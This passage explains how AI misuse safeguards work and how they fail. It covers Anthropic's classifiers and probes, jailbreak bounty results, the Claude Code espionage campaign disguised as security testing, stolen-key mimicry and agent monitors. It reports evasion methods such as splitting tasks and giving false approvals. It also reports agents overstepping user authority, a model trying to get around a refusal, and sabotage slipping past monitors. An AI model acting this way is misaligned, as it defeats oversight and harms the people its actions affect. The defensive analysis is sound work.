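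Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first and then the answer in small batches of tokens as Claude writes it, keeping the prompt in its context. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier did the job well. But it was larger than the old output classifier, and using it to check answers increased the guardrail's compute use by half.

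Anthropic tested both designs in bounty programmes with eight questions. It counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate per attempt.

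These counts are too small to prove much. The exchange classifier faced about a quarter of the attempts, so even if the two designs were equally secure, it would have two or fewer of the 15 weaknesses roughly 25% of the time. The old design also guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded the stronger Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the difference in models hardly matters, because the classifiers provided most of the protection in the 2025 tests. A stronger model might refuse more by itself, but it might also understand complicated disguises better, so the difference could favour either design.

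The better evidence for the exchange classifier is the reasoning behind it and the time the most successful attacks took. Four attacks on the old design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same, and the attacker reported spending 100 hours on it.

### A cheap first stage

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues added a smaller classifier that screens everything and passes only what looks suspicious to a larger one, which makes the decision. The first stage can tolerate many false positives because a flag there leads to a second check, not a refusal.

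The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one and passes about a tenth of traffic on to it. If the large one uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the two together use an average of about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. Newer models and more efficient software brought the total to less than a fifth of the compute used by the original exchange classifier.

This arrangement weakens security because an exchange is blocked only if both stages flag it, so an attacker needs to get past only one of them. Anthropic's researchers therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks they had collected. Microsoft's antivirus researchers and others have instead used several models to catch attacks that one would miss.

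Bounty testers made 569,000 attempts and found five serious weaknesses in this system, about the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. None of their attacks got it to answer all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the system, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is better evidence of what a determined attacker could do than the bounty results.

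### Linear probes

The next step was to use work that Claude does anyway. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that it uses to choose the next one. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads them:

pₜ = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, W holds a weight for each of them, and b is a constant. The function σ turns the weighted sum of the activations, plus b, into a probability. Training sets W and b using examples of harmful and harmless exchanges.

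A single odd token can produce a very high total, and since one flag stops the answer, the probe would often interrupt harmless ones. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the totals, zₜ = W · ψₜ + b, over the last M tokens before applying σ:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) ÷ M

Suppose M is 4 and the last four totals are −3, −3, 5 and −3. The 5 alone would give a probability of 99%, but the average is −1, which gives 27%. If the totals are 2, 3, 2 and 3, none is as high as 5, but the average is 2.5, which gives 92%. The researchers found that a window of about 16 tokens worked best, and that shorter and much longer windows let more attacks through. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

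A second difficulty in training was that the labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score them before they are complete. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph before one of them becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate of harm towards 50% throughout that paragraph. The researchers instead gave most weight to the tokens that the probe rated most likely to be harmful. The probe could then rate the opening as harmless without a penalty, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer incurred a large one.

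A probe takes very little compute to run. The researchers estimate that one that reads every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate small language model needs about 8 billion.

On a static test of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly as few as the larger separate classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Averaging the two worked better than using either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. The researchers chose the weights using the same test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

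Anthropic argues that internal activity is much harder for an attacker to manipulate than text. There is good reason to expect this, because a disguised request is useful only if Claude understands it, and that understanding has to appear somewhere in the activations. But a linear probe may miss it by reading the wrong activations. In a small test in Rahman's *Truth Lies Deep* (2026), probes on the last layer of three small models caught as few as 18% of disguised prompts, while probes on an early layer caught 58% to 65%.

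### The production system

The final design uses a probe as the first stage. If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a separate classifier also scores it, and the system combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's. The table compares all four designs, with costs relative to the first.

| Design | Model guarded | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Traffic refused |
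|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | Opus 4 | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025, during which the system ran in the background. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Anthropic describes the result as an 87% drop in refusals from the first generation's 0.38%. However, Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the first generation had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the drop from that is about a third. The reduction in cost is much more impressive, since the whole system adds only about 1% to the cost of running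 a large Claude model.

If harmful exchanges were as rare as in the first section's example, at most 2% of these flags would be correct.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours, and no attack that answered all eight questions in half the detail of an unguarded model. This was the lowest rate of the four, but the counts are again very small. If the production system had the same rate as the two-stage design before it, testers would still have found one or no weaknesses in 198,000 attempts almost half the time. The bounty results are therefore only weak evidence that it is more secure than the two-stage design, which outside experts had broken.

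By May 2026, researchers had an attack that worked reliably on the classifiers then in use. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking against Anthropic's classifier for biological weapons. It got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful prompts past the classifier, depending on the Claude model. Most of the other 27 jailbreaks they tried almost never got through. The classifiers were much less effective against an attacker with the means to search for a new method than against the methods people usually try.

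### A larger safety margin

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it extended the classifiers to cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Flagged requests now went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, for an answer instead of being refused, and Anthropic told the user. This happened in under 5% of sessions. That rate is far higher than the production system's 0.05%, but the earlier figure counts exchanges rather than sessions, and the new classifiers screen for much more.

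The older model makes each false positive less disruptive for the user, so Anthropic could set a lower threshold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the result a "safety margin", in which the classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. Operators usually face the opposite pressure, to raise the threshold when false alarms pile up.

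Bounty testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way past the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged ordinary programming work more often. According to Anthropic, the technique reached only into the safety margin, and weaker models could do everything it unlocked.

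Anthropic has also begun to use Claude as a monitor. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess the conversation it has just had by adding a short instruction after each answer. Claude has already processed the text, so this takes little extra compute. At a 1% false positive rate, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. That false positive rate would be far too high for refusals but may be acceptable for choosing which conversations to review. The results measure agreement with another classifier, so they do not account for harm that both missed.

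### What a disguise costs the attacker

To get past the 2002 system-call monitor, Wagner and Soto had to give up the interactive command line that the original attack provided. Disguising an attack on a language model can also make it less effective, because the model may give worse answers when it has to work through a complicated prompt.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured the loss of accuracy that jailbreaks can cause. Answers about weapons are hard to grade, so they trained models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics, then used jailbreaks to get the answers. Some jailbreaks left accuracy almost intact, while others cut it by up to 92%.

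Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks on the first generation of classifiers affected the model's performance on GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four options, so the first attack left little of the model's ability. The researchers were not reassured, because the two attacks' effects differed so much that they expected attackers to find others that reduce performance less.

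Zhu and colleagues' results suggest they were right. The team applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models on five science tests, and for each jailbreak they counted the best of ten ways of asking, as a persistent attacker would. On average, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, with as much time to reason as it could use, lost 7.7%. Weaker models often failed to work out the disguised question, while stronger ones could decode it and still answer. Anthropic has released much stronger models since, and the trend suggests that they would lose even less accuracy.

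Jailbreaks still reduced performance in some cases, and the loss was larger on questions that required reasoning than on questions of memory. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and by 12.0% on a test of biological knowledge. In a preliminary test with only some of the jailbreaks, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent fell by 40% on average, possibly because errors build up over a long task.

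The averages are also not quite what a defender needs, because most of the 28 jailbreaks could not get past the classifiers. An attacker will choose the working disguise that reduces the model's accuracy least. Some elaborate disguises got 52% to 92% of prompts past the classifiers but reduced accuracy by about a third, which would be a real obstacle. Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced it by less than 5%, and the versions that fooled the classifier best reduced it no more than the others did. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on this loss of accuracy when they argue that a model is safe. That seems right for questions and answers, where their evidence is strongest. They tested only Claude models, and used harmless questions in place of harmful ones.

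### Added text and suspicion

Monotonic malware classifiers resist padding because nothing an attacker adds to a file can lower its score. Sharma and colleagues built a limited form of this rule into the output classifier. Over the course of training, they gradually replaced its score for each token with the highest score so far:

sₜ = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ)

Suppose four tokens score 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Their average is about 0.28, and each harmless token that followed would lower it further, while the maximum would stay at 0.7. Stopping the answer when the score reaches the threshold has the same effect, because later text can't undo the stop.

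The rule suits answers because working instructions are still dangerous when a warning or a page of poetry follows them. But it only protects against text added after the instructions. Each token's score depends on everything before it, so an earlier passage can still lower the scores of all the tokens that follow.

Under a stricter rule, no added text could lower suspicion, wherever it appeared. Extra strings in a malicious file do nothing when the program runs, but extra words in a prompt can change what the user is asking for. "How do I kill" sounds alarming until it is followed by "a frozen program on my laptop". A moderator may paste a threatening message and ask whether to report it to the police. Under the strict rule, that prompt must score at least as high as the threat alone, so a classifier that blocks the threat also blocks the moderator's question. The classifier would either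 block everyone who quotes, reports or asks about something harmful, or need a threshold so high that it missed harmful requests.

A text guardrail has to let context lower the harm score it assigns, and an attacker can write that context as easily as anyone else. In July 2026 Anthropic described a class of security work, such as breaking into a network to test it, in which legitimate and harmful requests differ only in who is doing the work and what authorisation they have. A user can state both in a prompt, but a classifier that reads only the conversation can't check either. Anthropic decided to block such requests on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it trusted, and gave selected organisations a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

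## A spying campaign presented as security testing, 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group of spies had been using Claude to break into computer networks while claiming to test the networks' security. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful. Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said China does not support hacking.

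The group had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A person chose the target. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords, and copied and sorted data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of this work without human help. People made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, such as whether to move from finding weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

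Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

### How the operators disguised the work

The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Many organisations hire such firms to attack their systems and report weaknesses, a service called penetration testing.

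The framework also split each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The framework kept track of the whole attack, so the copies didn't need to be told what their tasks were for.

Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because it went on for so long. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Claude also received far more data than it produced, which suggested that it was processing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. A monitor can measure the duration, request rate, and volume of input and output without interpreting the wording of any request.

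Some of the later tasks looked less like honest testing. For example, Claude sorted one technology company's data by its intelligence value. Testers sometimes copy data to prove they can, but they have little reason to rank it this way. A monitor that checked individual requests more carefully might have caught tasks like this one, though probably not the scanning and password checks.

### Doubts about the evidence

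Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised Anthropic for not publishing indicators of compromise, which are the internet addresses and other traces that defenders use to look for an attacker. The news site CyberScoop reported that he also thought the techniques were available off the shelf and that outsiders could verify little of the account. Other researchers called the account "made up" or exaggerated, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covered doubts about how much Claude did alone.

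Anthropic inferred that share from the speed, volume and pattern of requests and didn't define a unit of work, so the figure is hard to assess. In the two examples that include times, people contributed at most about 14% of the working time, which roughly fits the estimate. But working time may understate the human role, because choosing a target takes a minute and may matter more than hours of scanning.

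The day after publication, Anthropic corrected one error in its summary, which had claimed "thousands of requests per second" instead of thousands in total. Its next major report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), addressed part of Beaumont's complaint by including indicators of compromise for several groups.

The critics were right that the techniques were familiar, and Anthropic had itself written that the group relied mostly on open-source tools. But the critics mainly disputed how novel and autonomous the attack was, which is separate from whether the pretence of security testing fooled Claude. Outsiders can't check whether it did because only Anthropic has the conversations, though it is easy to believe, since honest testers ask for the same things.

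### Why a closer reading may not help

Like the nurse and the poisoner in the first section, a spy and an honest tester can send exactly the same message, such as a request to check whether a server has a known flaw. Bayes' theorem shows what a monitor can learn from the message:

odds of an attacker after reading = odds before × P(message | attacker) ÷ P(message | honest tester)

If both are equally likely to send the message, the last two terms cancel and the odds stay the same, however capable the monitor is. The useful facts are outside the message: who is asking, whether the server's owner has agreed, and what else the same person has asked for.

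An account's other requests help identify an attacker if each is slightly more typical of attackers than of testers. Suppose one account in 1,001 belongs to an attacker, so the odds are 1 to 1,000, and attackers are 1.2 times as likely as testers to send each request. One request barely changes the odds. If the requests are independent, 30 of them multiply the odds by about 237, to roughly 1 to 4, and 50 bring the odds to about 9 to 1.

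An attacker can weaken this evidence by using more accounts. Spreading fifty requests over ten accounts leaves five in each, and five requests multiply the odds for an account by only 2.5.

A set of requests can also look suspicious when no single request does. An account that probes 30 unrelated organisations within a few weeks is unusual, although a large testing firm might do the same for 30 clients. Even a complete record of the account's activity would not show whether those organisations had agreed to be tested.

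### Monitoring whole accounts

After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing early detection for attacks that AI carries out mostly by itself. It also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most dangerous users stood out less for their technical skill than for how they organised the AI's work. Anthropic added this kind of behaviour to what its monitors look for.

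This fits the 2025 campaign, where the framework was more distinctive than the requests. But the analysis covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it can't show how many attackers account-level monitoring misses. Attackers who imitate an ordinary customer's pattern of use are the least likely to be among the 832 it caught.

An attacker can pass as a customer by using the customer's API key, a secret code, like a password, that software usually sends to identify itself to an AI company. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons) used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. According to Anthropic, this person searched public software packages for exposed keys and rotated between them, so the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. The hacktivist used only stolen keys throughout the month-long campaign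 and got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

Using a stolen key is mimicry aimed at an account-level monitor, because the account has a real owner, a real history and a steady flow of legitimate requests. The monitor can still check whether new requests suit the account, much as ProvAgent checks whether a process behaves like the program it is named after. Requests to scan networks would be out of place on a key previously used only to answer hotel guests' questions. They would stand out much less on a key stolen from a security firm.

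Unauthorised resellers sell access through keys and accounts that they keep replacing, so one account may contain requests from many people, and one person's requests may be spread over many accounts. This makes it hard to learn much about any individual by adding up an account's activity.

Account-level monitoring also gives honest users less privacy. A company has to keep records of their activity to add it up over weeks, and its staff may need to read some of those records. Security teams discuss flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so their stored conversations would be valuable to a thief.

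### Verified access for security professionals

A company can also ask users to prove who they are. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict how most people can use their strongest models for cybersecurity, and relax the restrictions for professionals they have verified.

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* that OpenAI began expanding the programme in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. Companies now apply through *Request Daybreak Access*, where OpenAI asks for extra identification and a description of their professional use. OpenAI does not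 expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

Anthropic publishes more detailed rules. In October 2026 it replaced a single level of access with three, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration tests, writing code that exploits flaws | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
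| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual applicant must show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration testing firm applying for Red Team Access can show a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent contract, test report or client reference. The US government takes part in reviews for Specialized Access. No tier allows extortion, mass destruction of data or attacks that shut down a service.

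Unverified users can still ask Claude to review code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts. Anthropic's classifiers may interrupt them if they analyse malware or test whether a flaw is exploitable.

To see why this division can be useful, suppose 10,000 people want help with penetration testing, and 100 of them are criminals. Blocking everyone stops all 100 criminals but also 9,900 honest people. If 8,000 honest people and 10 criminals pass verification, blocking the rest stops 90 criminals and only 1,900 honest people. But the ten criminals who pass face fewer safeguards than before. If they are the most capable, as a state-backed group with a real company behind it might be, the programme could help the attackers who matter most.

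### What verification costs and what it misses

Some honest professionals can't get the access they need. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, however experienced they are. A firm that tests its clients' systems needs a second approval for that work. Verified users still get some wrong refusals. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons an organisation might not qualify, including the laws of the place where it operates and the risk that someone could force it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

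Verified users generally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, and by default its staff must be able to review what its automatic monitors flag. Some organisations with an existing exemption can avoid retention. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. They would still have to keep records, but this would reduce the risk of storing so many sensitive conversations in one place.

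Verification is much better at establishing who users are than which systems they may attack. Anthropic asks some applicants to confirm that a person with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. It does not ask for a list of approved targets, so a verified user could pass off an unauthorised attack as another approved test. Anthropic would have to detect the attack from the user's activity, as it did in 2025, but it would know whom to report.

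The same person can be both a tester and a criminal. In one of the 2026 cases, an attacker claimed to have collected rewards, known as bug bounties, of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. People who earn bug bounties can apply for Defense Access. An identity check could have correctly confirmed who this attacker was and still missed the danger.

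Other criminals pretend to be someone else. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that used bots to get past identity checks at financial exchanges and online marketplaces. It also tricked victims into completing real identity checks on websites it controlled, then used the verified sessions itself. Microsoft's signing service probably had a similar problem when criminals used stolen identities to obtain certificates. The Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

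Stolen keys are easier to guard against, because a company can make them expire. Anthropic requires members of the programme who use API keys to replace them at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will stop accepting keys for Defense Access. One group in the 2026 report used a single stolen key for about three weeks, which either rule would have prevented.

Few results have been published. Anthropic found no cyber misuse of its restricted Mythos models or of Fable between December 2025 and August 2026, though it found many cases involving its less capable models. But Mythos was available only to a small group of organisations, starting in April, and Fable 5 did not come out until June. Anthropic's findings would also exclude any attacker disguised well enough to avoid detection. OpenAI says it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government institutes in the United States and Britain to evaluate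 its abilities and safeguards, which is different from testing whether an impostor could pass the identity checks.

### Disguise and speed in the attacks of 2026

The 2026 cases combine disguise with speed and volume in very different proportions. The table covers the main cyberattacks in Anthropic's September report.

| Attackers | Disguise | Speed and volume |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | AI agents altered malware until security products stopped detecting it | More than 20 target organisations |
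| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | Stolen passwords and API keys | 1.8 million Android apps searched for passwords and keys |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | Little, apart from getting past checks for bots | About 50 target organisations, and over a dozen possible new flaws found in a month |
| Russian-speaking criminals | Victims' API keys, fake accounts | About 30 AI companies attacked in about four days |
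| French-speaking hacktivist | Requests mixed with those of the stolen keys' owners | 42 targets |

The Russian espionage group's method resembles the self-rewriting viruses in the first section more than strict mimicry. The hacktivist's use of stolen keys is the clearest case of mimicry. The Chinese-speaking group's advantage was mostly speed, since its agents looked for flaws around the clock.

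Anthropic also describes a disguise aimed at Claude itself. A Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic used Claude to score its staff's articles, partly on their politics. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operator gave the weighting a neutral name and kept the scoring.

Anthropic concludes that none of the cyberattacks needed a technique new to defenders. AI reduced the human labour they took. One ShinyHunters affiliate collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

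In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Security companies were tracking the same trend, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The attackers were using AI frameworks originally built for red-teaming. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported the NCSC's finding that these frameworks worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people but exploited no new kinds of weakness.

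This rise is almost entirely in speed and volume. The NCSC described the frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, though it warned that future ones might be designed more for stealth. But a framework that kept to a human tester's pace to avoid detection would lose much of its advantage.

Many of these attackers used cheap open models, which they can run on their own computers, or bought access from illegal resellers. People who download a model have no account for a company to monitor, and the company can't check their identity. Verified access therefore protects only the models that companies keep under their own control, which are generally the strongest. Targets have to defend themselves against attacks that use other models. The NCSC thought that standard security practice could prevent nearly every attack it had seen, and fixing a known flaw works equally well whether or not the attacker's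 requests look legitimate.

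## Monitors that watch AI agents at work

An AI agent can run commands, send messages and change databases, so companies monitor what agents do as well as what users ask for. An outside attacker may steer the agent with a prompt injection in a file or web page. An agent can also do harm without being attacked, if it misunderstands its instructions, goes further than the user wanted or, in principle, pursues a goal of its own.

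A system-call monitor reads what the operating system recorded, so an attacker can choose which calls to make but can't misreport them. An AI agent's record also contains explanations, progress reports and summaries that the agent wrote itself. If an agent deletes a folder and writes that the user approved this, the monitor can be sure of the deletion but not of the approval. A monitor that accepts such claims will pass some harmful deletions because of how the agent described them, whether the agent is lying, mistaken or repeating something from an injection.

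### What Claude Code's monitor reads

Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, and many had probably stopped reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement, introduced in March 2026, in which a language model approves or blocks actions.

Claude can take many actions without going through this classifier. It can use allowlisted tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and it can edit files inside the project folder because the user can review those edits later. The classifier checks all other actions, including most commands and web requests.

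The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the exact actions the agent is trying to take. Software removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the tools' outputs, such as the text of a web page, because they can contain prompt injections. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a website. The classifier never receives the file, but it can still block the agent from sending passwords to a site the user didn't mention.

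Withholding information from a monitor that watches an AI agent can help the defender, because the attacker may have written that information. In other settings, it usually helps the attacker, as it did when system-call detectors ignored arguments. Even with agents, the monitor may need what was withheld. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or made it up.

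When Anthropic added the agent's messages and tool outputs to the classifier's input, the classifier caught fewer real cases of Claude overstepping. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest cases but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

A separate monitor scans tool outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection. An attacker therefore has to get past that monitor, redirect the agent despite any warning, and get it to choose an action the classifier accepts.

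### How often auto mode misses

The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. It then rechecks whatever was flagged, more slowly and with written reasoning.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 cases) | Real overreach missed (52 cases) | Synthetic data theft missed (1,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

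The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to tidy up a proposed code change, and the classifier might take this as permission to overwrite the change's history. As with penetration testing, whether the action is acceptable depends on permission, but this monitor can at least look for that permission in the user's conversation with Claude.

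When the classifier blocks an action, Claude can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it has to stop and ask the user. This limits how often a misdirected agent can probe the classifier. Most false positives do little harm, since Claude only has to retry once.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. In August, Anthropic reported on 1,053 paid testers who had worked on coding tasks while approving Claude's commands. At one point the researchers replaced an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, and those who had already seen at least 50 requests blocked it only about 5% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is very large, though the testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less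 careful than usual.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after seeing some of them, and the miss rate over all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed. This is good evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to known examples, but weaker evidence that the classifier would catch an attacker who studies the new version.

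In a third test, by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time with auto mode off, so the monitor had almost no successful attacks to stop. The attacks had also been optimised against an older Claude model.

besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test with much less favourable results. The test used 128 scenarios that varied, among other things, how much an action would affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones (19.8%).

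The summary's rates for the 160 actions that should have reached the classifier imply that it missed 64 of the 115 and that the other 51 passed without a check. A better classifier would not have caught those 51, because the rules about what to send it left them out. The 81% and Anthropic's 17% come from very different collections of actions, so neither is a general miss rate.

### OpenAI's monitor reads the reasoning

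According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's internal monitor reads the agent's inputs, actions, tool outputs and chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The monitor covers all internal use of Astra with tools, including tests and training runs, and can page staff, who can stop the work.

The monitored agent also writes its own chain of thought, but OpenAI argues that chains of thought reveal things that actions don't. A command that destroys data is suspicious whatever the agent was thinking, but if an agent does badly on a safety test, its actions alone may not show whether it failed on purpose. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a hard task inside unrelated text. However, Astra can do more without written reasoning than earlier models could, and its chains of thought reveal less.

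Both companies' positions are reasonable, and Anthropic calls the two kinds of monitoring complementary. It makes sense for a classifier that must approve each action to ignore the agent's justifications. A monitor that looks for hidden intentions needs to read the agent's reasoning, but it shouldn't treat an innocent explanation as proof of good intentions.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with it and graded its behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at that level, compared with 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model received any at level 4. About 7,400 more of Astra's tasks (13.62%) received flags at level 1 or 2.

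These figures count flags, so they don't show how many flags were correct or what the monitor missed. Flags could also drop because misbehaviour had become harder to see, which can happen when the reasoning reveals less. Other results suggest that Astra did behave better. In a test where a second model had just refused to allow an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra never did.

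OpenAI also instructed Astra to carry out hidden sabotage in a reconstruction of its systems. A monitor that read everything and had a very low threshold for flagging caught almost all of it. The production system pages the security team only for its most urgent flags, and it sometimes gave the sabotage a lower priority. OpenAI found in its published tests that detection can fall when the monitored model knows about the monitor.

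In September, OpenAI extended similar monitoring to outside customers. Its guide for developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work. The monitor can stop some conversations, but it runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before the monitor reacts. Anthropic's classifier checks the action before it happens, which is safer but delays the agent.

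### Fifty reviews for 10,000 actions

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and its staff have time to review only the 50 with the highest suspicion scores, or 0.5%. The cutoff then depends on how much time the staff have, not on how dangerous an action is. A harmful action escapes review if at least 50 others score higher, which is more likely on a day when engineers are running many unusual but legitimate jobs. The staff also learn nothing about the harmful actions they miss, because they never review anything below the top 50.

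If they pick the 50 at random instead, the score doesn't matter. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 actions are bad. The chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − (9,900/10,000 × 9,899/9,999 × … × 9,851/9,951) ≈ 40%.

A disguise that lowers the score does not change this figure. But if there is only one bad action, the chance is 0.5%, so random review is a poor defence against a single disastrous command.

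Operators combine the two methods because each covers a weakness of the other. If the staff review the 40 highest-scoring actions and 10 random ones each day, they still see the most suspicious actions. If the monitor gives low scores to 100 bad actions every day, the ten random reviews have about a 10% chance of finding one that day and about a 95% chance over 30 days. Random reviews also show how much the monitor misses. If 300 of them find no bad actions, the staff can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the actions are bad, although that could still mean almost 100 a day.

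This assumes that reviewers recognise every bad action they see. If they recognise only half, the 40% drops to about 22%. Anthropic's testers recognised far fewer than half, though a specialist with 50 cases to read should do better than someone approving commands during other work.

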